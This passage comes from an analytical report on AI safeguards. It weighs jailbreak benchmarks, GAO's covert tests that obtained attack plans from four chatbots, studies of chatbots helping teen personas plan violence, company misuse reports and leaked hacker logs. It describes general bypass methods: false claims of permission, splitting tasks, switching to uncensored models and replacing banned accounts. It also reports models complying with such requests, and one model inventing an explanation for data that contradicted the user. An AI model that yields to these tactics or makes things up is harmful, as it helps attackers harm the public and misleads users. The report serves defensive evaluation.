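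All the prices leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's tools and of replacing lost accounts. In the invented example, perhaps 500 of the 875 attempts would fail. If each failure carried a 5% chance of a ban, as in the earlier arithmetic, the attacker would lose about 25 accounts before finding the jailbreak. The added cost depends on how hard new accounts are to get and whether the company notices that they belong to the same attacker.

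### What protected the models in biology

Some systems blocked requests before the model began to answer, which suggests they use a filter. The table shows how often plain requests were blocked this way, alongside the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
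| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both companies apparently had a working filter for biology and little or none for explosives or cyber. Grok's history fits this explanation. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no harder to break in the other domains. Defenses other than an early filter can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only about 1% of the plain chemical requests at this stage but yielded no universal jailbreak in chemistry, so its refusal training or later checks must have stopped the attacks.

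The automated judge may have missed some universal biology jailbreaks. When the researchers compared its verdicts with people's ratings of 600 replies, they found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the same judge found the ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. They still make the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology less certain than the absence in cyber, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

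The leaderboard also doesn't count false refusals. Every request in the test was harmful, so a system that refused everything would have got a perfect result. Fable 5 blocked all the plain requests before the model answered. The test took place in mid-July, when Fable 5 still had the very broad biology filters it launched with. The result is good evidence that those filters stopped this set of attacks, but it doesn't show whether the narrower filters Anthropic introduced later, which let through far more legitimate biology, would have done as well.

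Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results shouldn't be read as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He has a point, since Timm and colleagues chose requests whose harmful purpose was clear, deliberately didn't look for the most dangerous ones, and didn't check whether the answers were accurate. But they did require specific, usable detail, and jailbreaks now degrade strong models' answers less than they once did. Shah's objection is a reason to doubt that $278 is enough to obtain a weapon, but it doesn't explain why two competitors' models resisted the same attacks.

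Anthropic said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards turns this comparison into a pass-or-fail test for developers. It requires them to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. Other companies already stop these attacks with methods they have described publicly, so a developer can't excuse a failure by saying that perfect security is impossible.

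Timm and colleagues recommend five measures:

- monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it answers
- monitoring its internal activations
- filtering inputs and outputs independently of the model
- training the model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's
- testing combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones.

They do not claim that a model which passes is secure. The first version leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm, and, as with any public benchmark, developers could train for the test. FAR.AI plans to update the list, which should make training for it harder. The standard is most useful for identifying failures. If a random search costing a few hundred dollars can find a combination that gets past a product's safeguards, customers can tell without a full risk assessment that its developer could have done better.

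Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, now says that effective defences against such misuse are possible. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, introduces him as someone who doubted this until recently. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anka Reuel, who studies AI policy at Stanford, concluded that some companies know how to stop at least these attacks, and that the others should explain why they don't.

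### Models that anyone can modify

Attacking open-weight models is cheap, and developers can do little to make it more expensive. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI built TamperBench, a tool that runs a variety of attacks on such models in a standard way. The team tested 21 leading models and was able to modify every one to get past its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

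The findings that all 21 open-weight models and every hosted system can fail don't show how much work each failure took. The UK AI Security Institute partly answers this for open-weight models. It reports that removing their trained-in refusals is cheap, and that experts can break them about as fast as the least protected hosted models. The developer can't repair the damage afterwards because it no longer controls the copies.

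Hosted models can share some of this weakness if the company lets customers fine-tune them. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from FAR.AI, describes an attack that combines fine-tuning with jailbreaks. The attack removed safeguards more effectively than fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, in both hosted and open-weight models. Estimates of the cost of an attack through ordinary chat may therefore overstate the cost for a customer with fine-tuning access.

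### Whether the weakest system sets the level for everyone

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest advanced models attackers can reach, because attackers can choose which system to attack. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, said that if a major misuse incident happens soon, it will almost certainly involve a system whose developer hadn't used the best available safeguards.

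Casper is only forecasting, but his forecast follows from a reasonable view of how attackers behave. It also implies that the best safeguards work well enough to make attackers go elsewhere. Whether that reduces harm depends on what they can do there.

An attacker will want the most capable system they can afford to break, which may not be the one with the weakest guardrails. Suppose we score three systems out of 100 for how useful they would be to an attacker. System A scores 90 and costs $20,000 to jailbreak. System B scores 80 and costs $300. System C is an open-weight model that scores 70 and costs almost nothing. An attacker with $1,000 will use B. If A's developer doubles the cost of breaking it, nothing changes for this attacker. If B's developer raises its cost above $1,000, the attacker will have to use C. But if A's developer drops its guardrails, the attacker will switch to A.

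The system with the weakest guardrails determines how well everyone is protected only if it is as useful to an attacker as the others. Otherwise, guardrails on the leading model still limit access to capabilities the others lack, though the most valuable improvement may be at a company in the middle. Trying several systems also takes an attacker time, and each attempt gives a company a chance to notice.

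FAR.AI's methods show how much harmful material people can already get from the systems with the weakest guardrails. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, to produce both the harmful test requests and examples of what a harmful answer would contain. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused. For the 360 requests in the test, someone who broke Grok 4.5's guardrails would therefore gain only what its answers had that DeepSeek's lacked, such as greater accuracy or detail, and nobody has measured that difference.

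The Institute argues for strong guardrails on the leading systems because they delay attackers' access to new capabilities. It expects any given capability to become cheaper to build over time, and so harder to keep behind guardrails everywhere. In late 2025 it estimated, from outside data, that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. During that gap, strong guardrails can keep a new capability from most attackers while governments and defenders prepare, for instance by repairing the software flaws that the new models can find. The value of the delay depends on whether defenders can finish in that time. Several months may be enough to fix widely used software, but probably not to prepare a country for a new biological threat.

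## Covert tests of consumer chatbots

In a covert test, researchers use a public chatbot through ordinary accounts without telling the company. The test covers every guardrail, including the account monitoring that most benchmarks omit, and the company can't treat the testers differently from other customers. When testers announce a jailbreak found in other ways, the developer can often point to a guardrail that the test left out. Cisco's team, for example, attacked models without the filters of a finished product.

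Covert testing is much older than chatbots. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, has used it on border security. *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities* describes how GAO investigators with counterfeit documents crossed into the United States carrying radioactive material of a type that could be used in a dirty bomb. Testing in secret shows how guards behave on a normal day. Afterwards, GAO tells the organisation about the test and, if necessary, suggests how to fix the weakness.

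Covert testing also has drawbacks. Testers outside the company see only an answer, a refusal or a closed account, and usually can't tell which layer of safeguards was responsible. The company may update the product halfway through the test. Covert testers also can't easily send the thousands of prompts that a benchmark uses, because they would probably lose their accounts. Real attackers face the same difficulty, so this limit makes the test more realistic, but it also keeps the test small.

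### GAO's four attack plans

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO ran its tests in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). It chose the four most-used platforms as of April: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It based the choice on surveys and web traffic and considered American platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

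After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios. In one, the attacker wants to kill many people with a bomb, and in the other, to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D. It didn't publish which company was behind which letter or what its investigators typed.

All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators used common techniques to get past the guardrails on all four, and obtained a plan from each in less than 12 hours.

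| Platform | Method suggested | Target suggested | Timing suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb | Specific site in a major US city | Exact date and time |
| B | Bomb | Specific site in a major US city | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations, major US city | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations, major US city | Season of the year |

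Some accounts of the test differ from this table. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports two drone attacks where GAO lists one. GAO's own summary includes timing among the details each platform provided, although Platform C gave none.

The 12 hours is an upper limit for all four platforms, so it can't be used to rank them, and GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It also isn't comparable with the seven hours that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break a leading system's biology safeguards. Those experts wanted one method that would work on many questions, whereas GAO's investigators needed only enough answers for one plan.

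The test also gives a rare look at what companies do after a suspicious conversation. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether these were safety measures or errors. Neither removing text nor suspending an account does much once the user has read or copied the plan, though a late suspension could still help if the company also warned the police in time. Hassan wants companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

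### Whether the plans would have worked

GAO's investigators checked the plans by doing research, visiting the sites and interviewing experts. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, said investigators showed the bomb instructions to the commander of a bomb squad, who confirmed that the device would detonate (Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026)). Walsh also told Cybernews that the AI can't go to the store for the user. GAO didn't test every instruction, and it modified some checks for safety. It judged the plans "largely viable" and said that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied.

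The investigators also found mistakes. One proposed date didn't match any scheduled event. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that a plan hadn't accounted for. Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some minor problems but that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations" (false details that a model makes up). The wrong date seems to contradict this, since only the two platforms that produced the bomb plans gave exact dates, but he may have meant only the instructions for the device.

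These errors make the plans less useful but not useless, because a careful attacker could find them by checking, as the investigators did. GAO's evidence is better in one respect than that of most benchmarks, because a bomb squad commander is less likely than an automated judge to mistake an incoherent reply for a dangerous one.

### What the chatbots added

Anthropic objected that the test couldn't measure uplift because GAO hadn't compared the results with what a person could do without the chatbots. GAO itself said the information wasn't new. It saw the danger in how fast the platforms turned that information into viable plans, "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

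Yet GAO didn't measure that difference. According to IBTimes UK, GAO acknowledged in its reply to Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. "Weeks or months" may be a reasonable estimate, but to test it, GAO would have had to give the same task to a second group that had only a search engine, as researchers do in uplift trials.

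OpenAI instead argued that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT supplied from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses but also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

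GAO's table partly supports its answer. It shows that the platforms suggested the method and the target, which are both important. But someone still had to decide what to ask next, notice what was missing and put the information together. A novice with the same chatbot would have needed little more than patience if the chatbot did most of that work, but might have ended up with disconnected pieces of information if professional investigators did much of it.

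Outsiders can't settle this because GAO withheld the prompts, so readers have to take its word for how the plans came about. GAO had good reason to withhold them, since publishing them would have shown other people how to repeat the test. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them and perhaps strengthen its safeguards (Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). It didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request.

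### What four successes out of four can show

Suppose the four tests were a random sample of serious attempts to get an attack plan from a popular chatbot. All four succeeded, so the best single estimate of the success rate is 100%. With only four attempts, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 100%. The lower end is the success rate *p* at which four successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

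*p*⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.40

Even on this generous reading, the result is compatible with guardrails that block more than half of such attempts. For any one product, one success in one attempt gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%, which excludes almost no success rates.

The tests weren't a random sample, so strictly speaking neither interval applies. GAO chose the platforms for their popularity and worked with experts to choose the scenarios. Each attempt was hours of work by people who could change their approach after a refusal. Only the assignment of scenarios to platforms was random. This stopped GAO from giving a particular company the scenario it was most likely to fail, but it didn't make the attempts typical of what real attackers do.

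GAO accepted most of this, agreeing with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and didn't support comparisons between platforms. Even if the platforms were named, such a comparison would be weak, because a platform that did badly might have been tested on a scenario that was easier for an attacker.

None of these objections affects the narrower finding that GAO's investigators got past the guardrails of all four products, each in less than 12 hours. One success is enough to show that a product's guardrails can be bypassed, but GAO would need many more trials to estimate how often other people would succeed.

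The rate can be misleading anyway, as one company's own count shows. Walsh told an interviewer that the company, in discussions with GAO, had reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. By its count, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and in the rest the model steered the user towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but added that the investigators had still got what they were after.

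The company that reviewed 325 responses was probably OpenAI. FedScoop reports that OpenAI found three responses that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, OpenAI judged 0.9% of ChatGPT's responses to be failures, while GAO recorded a failure in its only test of ChatGPT. The two results are consistent. If each request had an independent 0.9% chance of a bad response, someone who sent 325 requests would get at least one bad response about 95% of the time.

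OpenAI's count may also understate how much useful material the chatbot gave. Three bad responses seem too few for a whole attack plan, so some of the plan may have come from responses that OpenAI considers acceptable. This would be a real case of the problem that Glukhov and colleagues described, in which a user builds something harmful out of harmless parts. Refusing the three requests that led to bad responses would then fix only part of the weakness.

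### Older models, and OpenAI's replay

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. The investigators had used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), and all four companies had newer models by November.

OpenAI tried to show the improvement by rerunning the requests behind the 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. Astra also refused the prompts that had led to the three bad responses. Nobody outside the company has verified these results.

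A replay sends the same prompts whatever the chatbot answers, whereas GAO's investigators adapted to each reply. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the replay is good evidence that the old conversations no longer work, but much weaker evidence that the same investigators would fail if they had another 12 hours. GAO could check this by repeating the covert test on current products.

In July, FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks for explosives in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models were newer than the ones GAO used. The results therefore offer some independent support for the claim of improvement, but more for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Google and SpaceXAI, which have both released models since. The tests don't show that any of the four would withstand GAO's approach, because FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, and someone with a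 single plan may need far fewer answers than a universal jailbreak provides.

GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States. SpaceXAI also said it moderates these accounts differently because they carry less risk than free or foreign accounts. GAO's result may therefore not hold for free accounts. But an attacker living in the United States can buy a subscription, and may find it worth buying if paying customers get looser moderation.

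### Plain requests from accounts posing as 13-year-olds

GAO's investigators had to work to get past the guardrails. In a study published in March 2026, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, and the broadcaster CNN instead made plain requests without using jailbreaks. Their results therefore measure how often chatbots fail when asked directly, not how well they resist attack.

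The researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios. These were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika (Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). The supposed boys lived in the United States or Ireland. The researchers based the scenarios on real kinds of attack in the US and the EU, such as school shootings and knife attacks, and signalled an interest in violence in the chats (Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*).

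Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, such as by giving advice on places to target or weapons to use (*‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*). The title of that news story is how DeepSeek ended a conversation about rifles. My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the user from violence.

The figure "eight in ten" doesn't show how much the chatbots differed, because one that helped in 51% of its responses counts the same as one that helped every time. Eighteen scenarios are also too few to rank chatbots with similar rates. If a chatbot helped in nine scenarios and refused in the other nine, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 26% to 74%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of such conversations. Asking several questions within each scenario adds less information than it seems to, because a chatbot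 that helps with the first question may well help with the rest.

The overall pattern is more certain than any one product's ranking. It would take an odd set of scenarios to make eight chatbots, most of them from different companies, help more often than not. But all ten faced the same scenarios, so if the researchers happened to choose ones that were unusually likely to elicit help, every product would look worse than it is.

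A chatbot can also assist a would-be attacker without providing much uplift. If it gives the address of a public building, for example, it may add very little to what a map would show. The CCDH researchers tested whether the chatbot would notice what the user had said about violence and stop helping, not how much uplift it provided. This is OpenAI's own policy. In its reply to GAO, the company said its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context.

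By that measure, these failures are harder to excuse than the ones GAO found, because here the user had given the chatbot a reason to refuse, while a biology question often gives no sign of what the user intends. Stricter guardrails for such conversations would block some novelists and some teenagers with a dark sense of humour, but would hinder legitimate users far less than broad filters on biology do.

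The age of the supposed users affects how to interpret the results. If companies apply stricter rules to young teenagers, adults might have got even more help, and if they don't, the lack of stricter rules is itself a weakness. For a boy who is thinking about attacking his school, being told to stop and talk to someone may matter more than whether he gets an address. Discouragement is therefore worth scoring separately from refusal, because a chatbot can refuse to answer without discouraging the user.

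### Whether these are failures of the product

Developers usually object that another layer might have caught the exploit, that few people could use it, or that no harm would follow.

Anthropic told GAO that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and so uses several layers. GAO's investigators used finished consumer products with whatever layers each company had switched on, and no layer stopped them in time. For those products in spring 2026, companies can no longer argue that the rest of the system would have prevented these failures.

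GAO hasn't shown how many people could do what its investigators did, though the use of common techniques suggests that it doesn't take a specialist. It also hasn't shown that the plans were better than what the same people could have made without AI. An attacker still has to get materials and avoid the police. Homeland Security News Wire argues that how much a weak chatbot matters depends on the other defences behind it, most of which it considers unfinished.

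The objection about exploits doesn't apply to the CCDH study, which used plain requests. When a chatbot helps with most such requests from someone who has hinted at violence, people can get that help without any special skill. This makes the study the better evidence of a product-level failure for the eight chatbots that usually assisted, at least if we expect a chatbot to refuse people who reveal violent intentions. It doesn't show how often real users have such conversations, or whether the answers have helped anyone hurt somebody.

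Claude's results show why neither kind of test can replace the other. It did best on plain requests in the CCDH study, yet GAO's investigators also got an attack plan from it. The versions may have differed, but the two results are not surprising together, because a chatbot can refuse an angry teenager who says what he wants and still help an adult who spends hours hiding it. The CCDH result is more relevant to a parent choosing a chatbot, and GAO's is more relevant to a counterterrorism official.

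## Records of real use and misuse

GAO's investigators and the CCDH researchers only posed as dangerous users. Evidence about people who actually intended harm comes from AI companies' traffic statistics and reports on accounts they banned, files that hackers left exposed, interviews, and court cases.

### What the companies catch

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish threat reports on how people misused their models and how the company responded. One of the best known, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. The hackers posed as employees of a legitimate security firm, and Claude did most of the hands-on work. Anthropic detected them in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it traced the operation and banned the accounts.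 By then a handful of the break-ins had succeeded.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers eight months of activity in seven areas of harm, describes a weapons workshop in northern Yemen that used Claude to write software for guiding and steering missiles. Anthropic didn't name the group, but Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* notes that the details suggest it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the area. Claude refused many of the requests but fulfilled others because the users hid their purpose and split the work between sessions. According to The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026), the group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and its engineers asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

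Anthropic's investigators eventually found the group and banned it. They had no evidence that it ever built a working guided weapon, but it had already made simulation software that runs without Claude. The guardrails clearly hindered the group. New rockets often fail anyway, so the failed test isn't evidence that the guardrails prevented a weapon.

Monitoring caught one of the biology cases much earlier. In May 2026, an automated classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but Anthropic found that the work would take place at a military facility. It banned the accounts, and the same people repeatedly tried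 to regain access (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*).

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that the company banned the researchers because they combined sensitive work with efforts to hide it. Anthropic couldn't tell whether they meant any harm, and some may have been ordinary scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude.

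OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and draft daily reports that put a value on each victim. A few users asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Most of this is routine office work, and a translation request contains little that would lead a filter to block it if the filter checks one message at a time. OpenAI thinks the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month when the company banned the accounts, but it based this mainly on what the scammers typed and couldn't verify their figures.

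In another case from the same report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI has evidence of this only because the user later came back and asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on the campaign.

### Why the detected cases are a minimum

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse and later analysed them. Automated safeguards found some and its investigators found others. To get from that number to the amount of misuse, one would need to know what share of it Anthropic catches:

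accounts misusing the model = accounts caught / share caught

If Anthropic caught half of the accounts involved in misuse, its 832 bans imply a total of 1,664. If it caught one in 20, the total is 16,640. The bans can't show which figure is closer, because they don't include the accounts Anthropic missed. For the same reason, a rise in bans could mean either more misuse or better detection.

Even as a minimum, 832 may be too high, because one person can hold several accounts and a company sometimes bans people who have done nothing wrong. The published case studies are an even smaller selection. Anthropic describes those in its September report as some of the most notable and sophisticated it has found, not typical misuse, so the five biology cases and four weapons cases can't be used to estimate how common either problem is.

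The reports show that monitoring sometimes catches serious misuse, including long projects whose individual steps looked acceptable, but that it sometimes does so late. They can't cover misuse of open-weight models on private computers, and the Chinese operators in OpenAI's case were also using such models.

### Logs from hackers' own machines

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log prompts on the user's computer. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected such logs from hackers who had accidentally exposed them online, as Talos's Nick Biasini explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs therefore include misuse that companies may not have noticed.

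Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026, concludes that guardrails gave little protection. The researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time, the user just claimed to own the target or have permission, or described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report security flaws), and the model went ahead. Some users also split a job into harmless-looking parts.

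The phrase "most of the time" can't be turned into a percentage success rate, because Talos doesn't give the number of logs or users and chose its examples to cover a range of activity. It describes its collection only as "a significant corpus".

The sample is also skewed, because it consists of people careless enough to expose their files and leaves out skilled hackers who cover their tracks. It probably over-represents people whose projects made progress, since a hacker who gives up after the first refusal has fewer tools and logs to leave on a server. Cisco also has a commercial interest, because it sells security products, and Biasini's advice to companies was "Don't trust model guardrails". But the individual conversations are persuasive regardless, because in them real users ask for harmful things and get them.

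They also show that the models resisted more than Talos's summary suggests, though often too late. One user with little grasp of programming asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test his own defences. The model built it. Once the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, the model objected repeatedly, but he already had the basic tool. Another user wanted to send messages to tens of millions of old email addresses. The model called the plan close to phishing, then dropped its objection after he claimed, without proof, that the recipients were his former customers. It also made up an explanation for data that contradicted him.

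A Spanish-speaking hacker looking for flaws in Telegram apps couldn't get past his model's refusals, so he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. FAR.AI had warned about this kind of move to a weaker system, so a request that a company records as refused may still have led to a successful attack.

Not every case in the report is a guardrail failure. Talos recovered a French-speaking hacker's instructions to the AI and the tools he used it to make, but no conversations from his break-ins to servers. In a case of secret cryptocurrency mining on other people's machines, the recovered conversations don't connect the AI to the mining tools. Some users who claimed permission apparently had it. One had given the assistant a list of the systems that a real bug bounty did and didn't allow him to test.

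That last user makes the others harder to judge. An honest tester and a criminal can both claim to have permission, so a model that rejected every such claim would be useless to the people who repair software. Biasini acknowledged that this puts the models "in a tough spot". A model could still ask for evidence, and in some of the logs it did, but inconsistently. In 64 sessions with one Portuguese-speaking user, the assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, yet in other conversations it accepted a brief claim that the user owned the server.

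Getting help didn't guarantee success. The same assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords for that user without a single login, and the French-speaking hacker got data from 54 of the 9,180 servers listed, or 0.6%. Talos found that users' results depended largely on their existing skill. Researchers who analysed more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums also found that criminals are trying AI but most lack the skills and resources to get much out of it, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools*. Forum posts have the opposite bias from Talos's files, because criminals who find something that works have good reason not to post about it.

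### Boko Haram's AI units

Interviews can reach people who don't appear in the companies' reports or in leaked files. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. They told her that both main factions had set up units to question chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and pass the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

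HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes in detail how the group's members dealt with guardrails. The chatbots sometimes refused questions about weapons, explosives and attacks, but former members said this was manageable. Foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, had taught selected commanders to get round refusals. When that didn't work, the users asked their trainers for help, and if an account was blocked, they switched to another. People outside Nigeria helped them manage accounts and pay for subscriptions.

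A ban deters a group like this far less than it deters a lone attacker. As calculated earlier, spare accounts that the company doesn't link restore most of an attacker's chance of success, and a group's members can also share what works.

Former Boko Haram members thought chatbots had made the group deadlier. They credited AI with more powerful bombs and with teaching them to attack in smaller, better coordinated groups. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* describes how they crossed a trench that had stopped fighters on motorcycles from reaching a military base. A commander had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, and the group asked AI how to do it, modified the bikes and practised. Some riders died in training, but the rest got across in a successful attack.

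Even here, the chatbot's contribution is unclear. The idea came from a film, and the group had mechanics and riders willing to risk their lives. The group might have worked out the jump without help, perhaps more slowly or with more deaths. A guardrail could hardly have blocked the chatbot's help with the jump unless the user mentioned the military base, because stunt riders ask the same question. Answering the questions about explosives was a much clearer failure, since guardrails are meant to prevent such answers.

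In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich says that the group's gains from AI look small individually but add up, and that its use of AI hasn't reached the level of catastrophic attacks. She didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled any attack that couldn't have happened otherwise.

The study is also weak evidence about current products. Juelich did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, but according to ADF Magazine, which covers African security, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. Most of what they described therefore happened before Anthropic switched on its weapons filters in May 2025. HSToday dates some of the training sessions as late as 2025, which is hard to reconcile with ADF's account. But the groups' methods of sharing tricks and replacing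 accounts don't depend on which model they use, and nobody has published a test of current guardrails against a team that works this way.

### Whether the chatbot made the difference

Official investigations can establish what a particular person asked a chatbot. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's responses had contained publicly available information and warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

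No one disputes that the soldier used a chatbot, but showing that it made the difference would require knowing what he would have done without it. He had military training and a search engine, so he had other ways to learn. The company reports also don't establish how much difference AI made. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts from one Russian-linked influence campaign got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

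Most of the evidence on self-harm comes from lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan, and that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and denied that it caused his death.

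These claims can all be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between. Chat logs can't fully show whether it caused the death, but whether the guardrails worked is a narrower question. If the complaint's count is right, the monitoring detected the danger hundreds of times and nothing effective followed, which is a failure of the product even if he would have died anyway.

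### How often it happens

Individual cases can't show how often guardrails fail. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations in which a failure could have occurred. Outsiders can sometimes count incidents, but only the company knows how many conversations there were.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this implies about 1.2 million people a week. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

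Both figures measure how many people might need a good answer, not how many got a bad one. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5, its newest model at the time, behaved as the company wanted in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million would not show how many people a week got a bad answer.

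The company came closer to reporting a failure rate when it estimated that the update had cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in real traffic by 65%, but it did not give the original share. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first leaves ten times as many bad answers. Anthropic's announcement that biology blocks on Fable 5 had fallen by about 85% also omits the starting figure.

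Rare events are hard to count even for a company that has all the data. As with the benchmark judges, a classifier's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates considerably.

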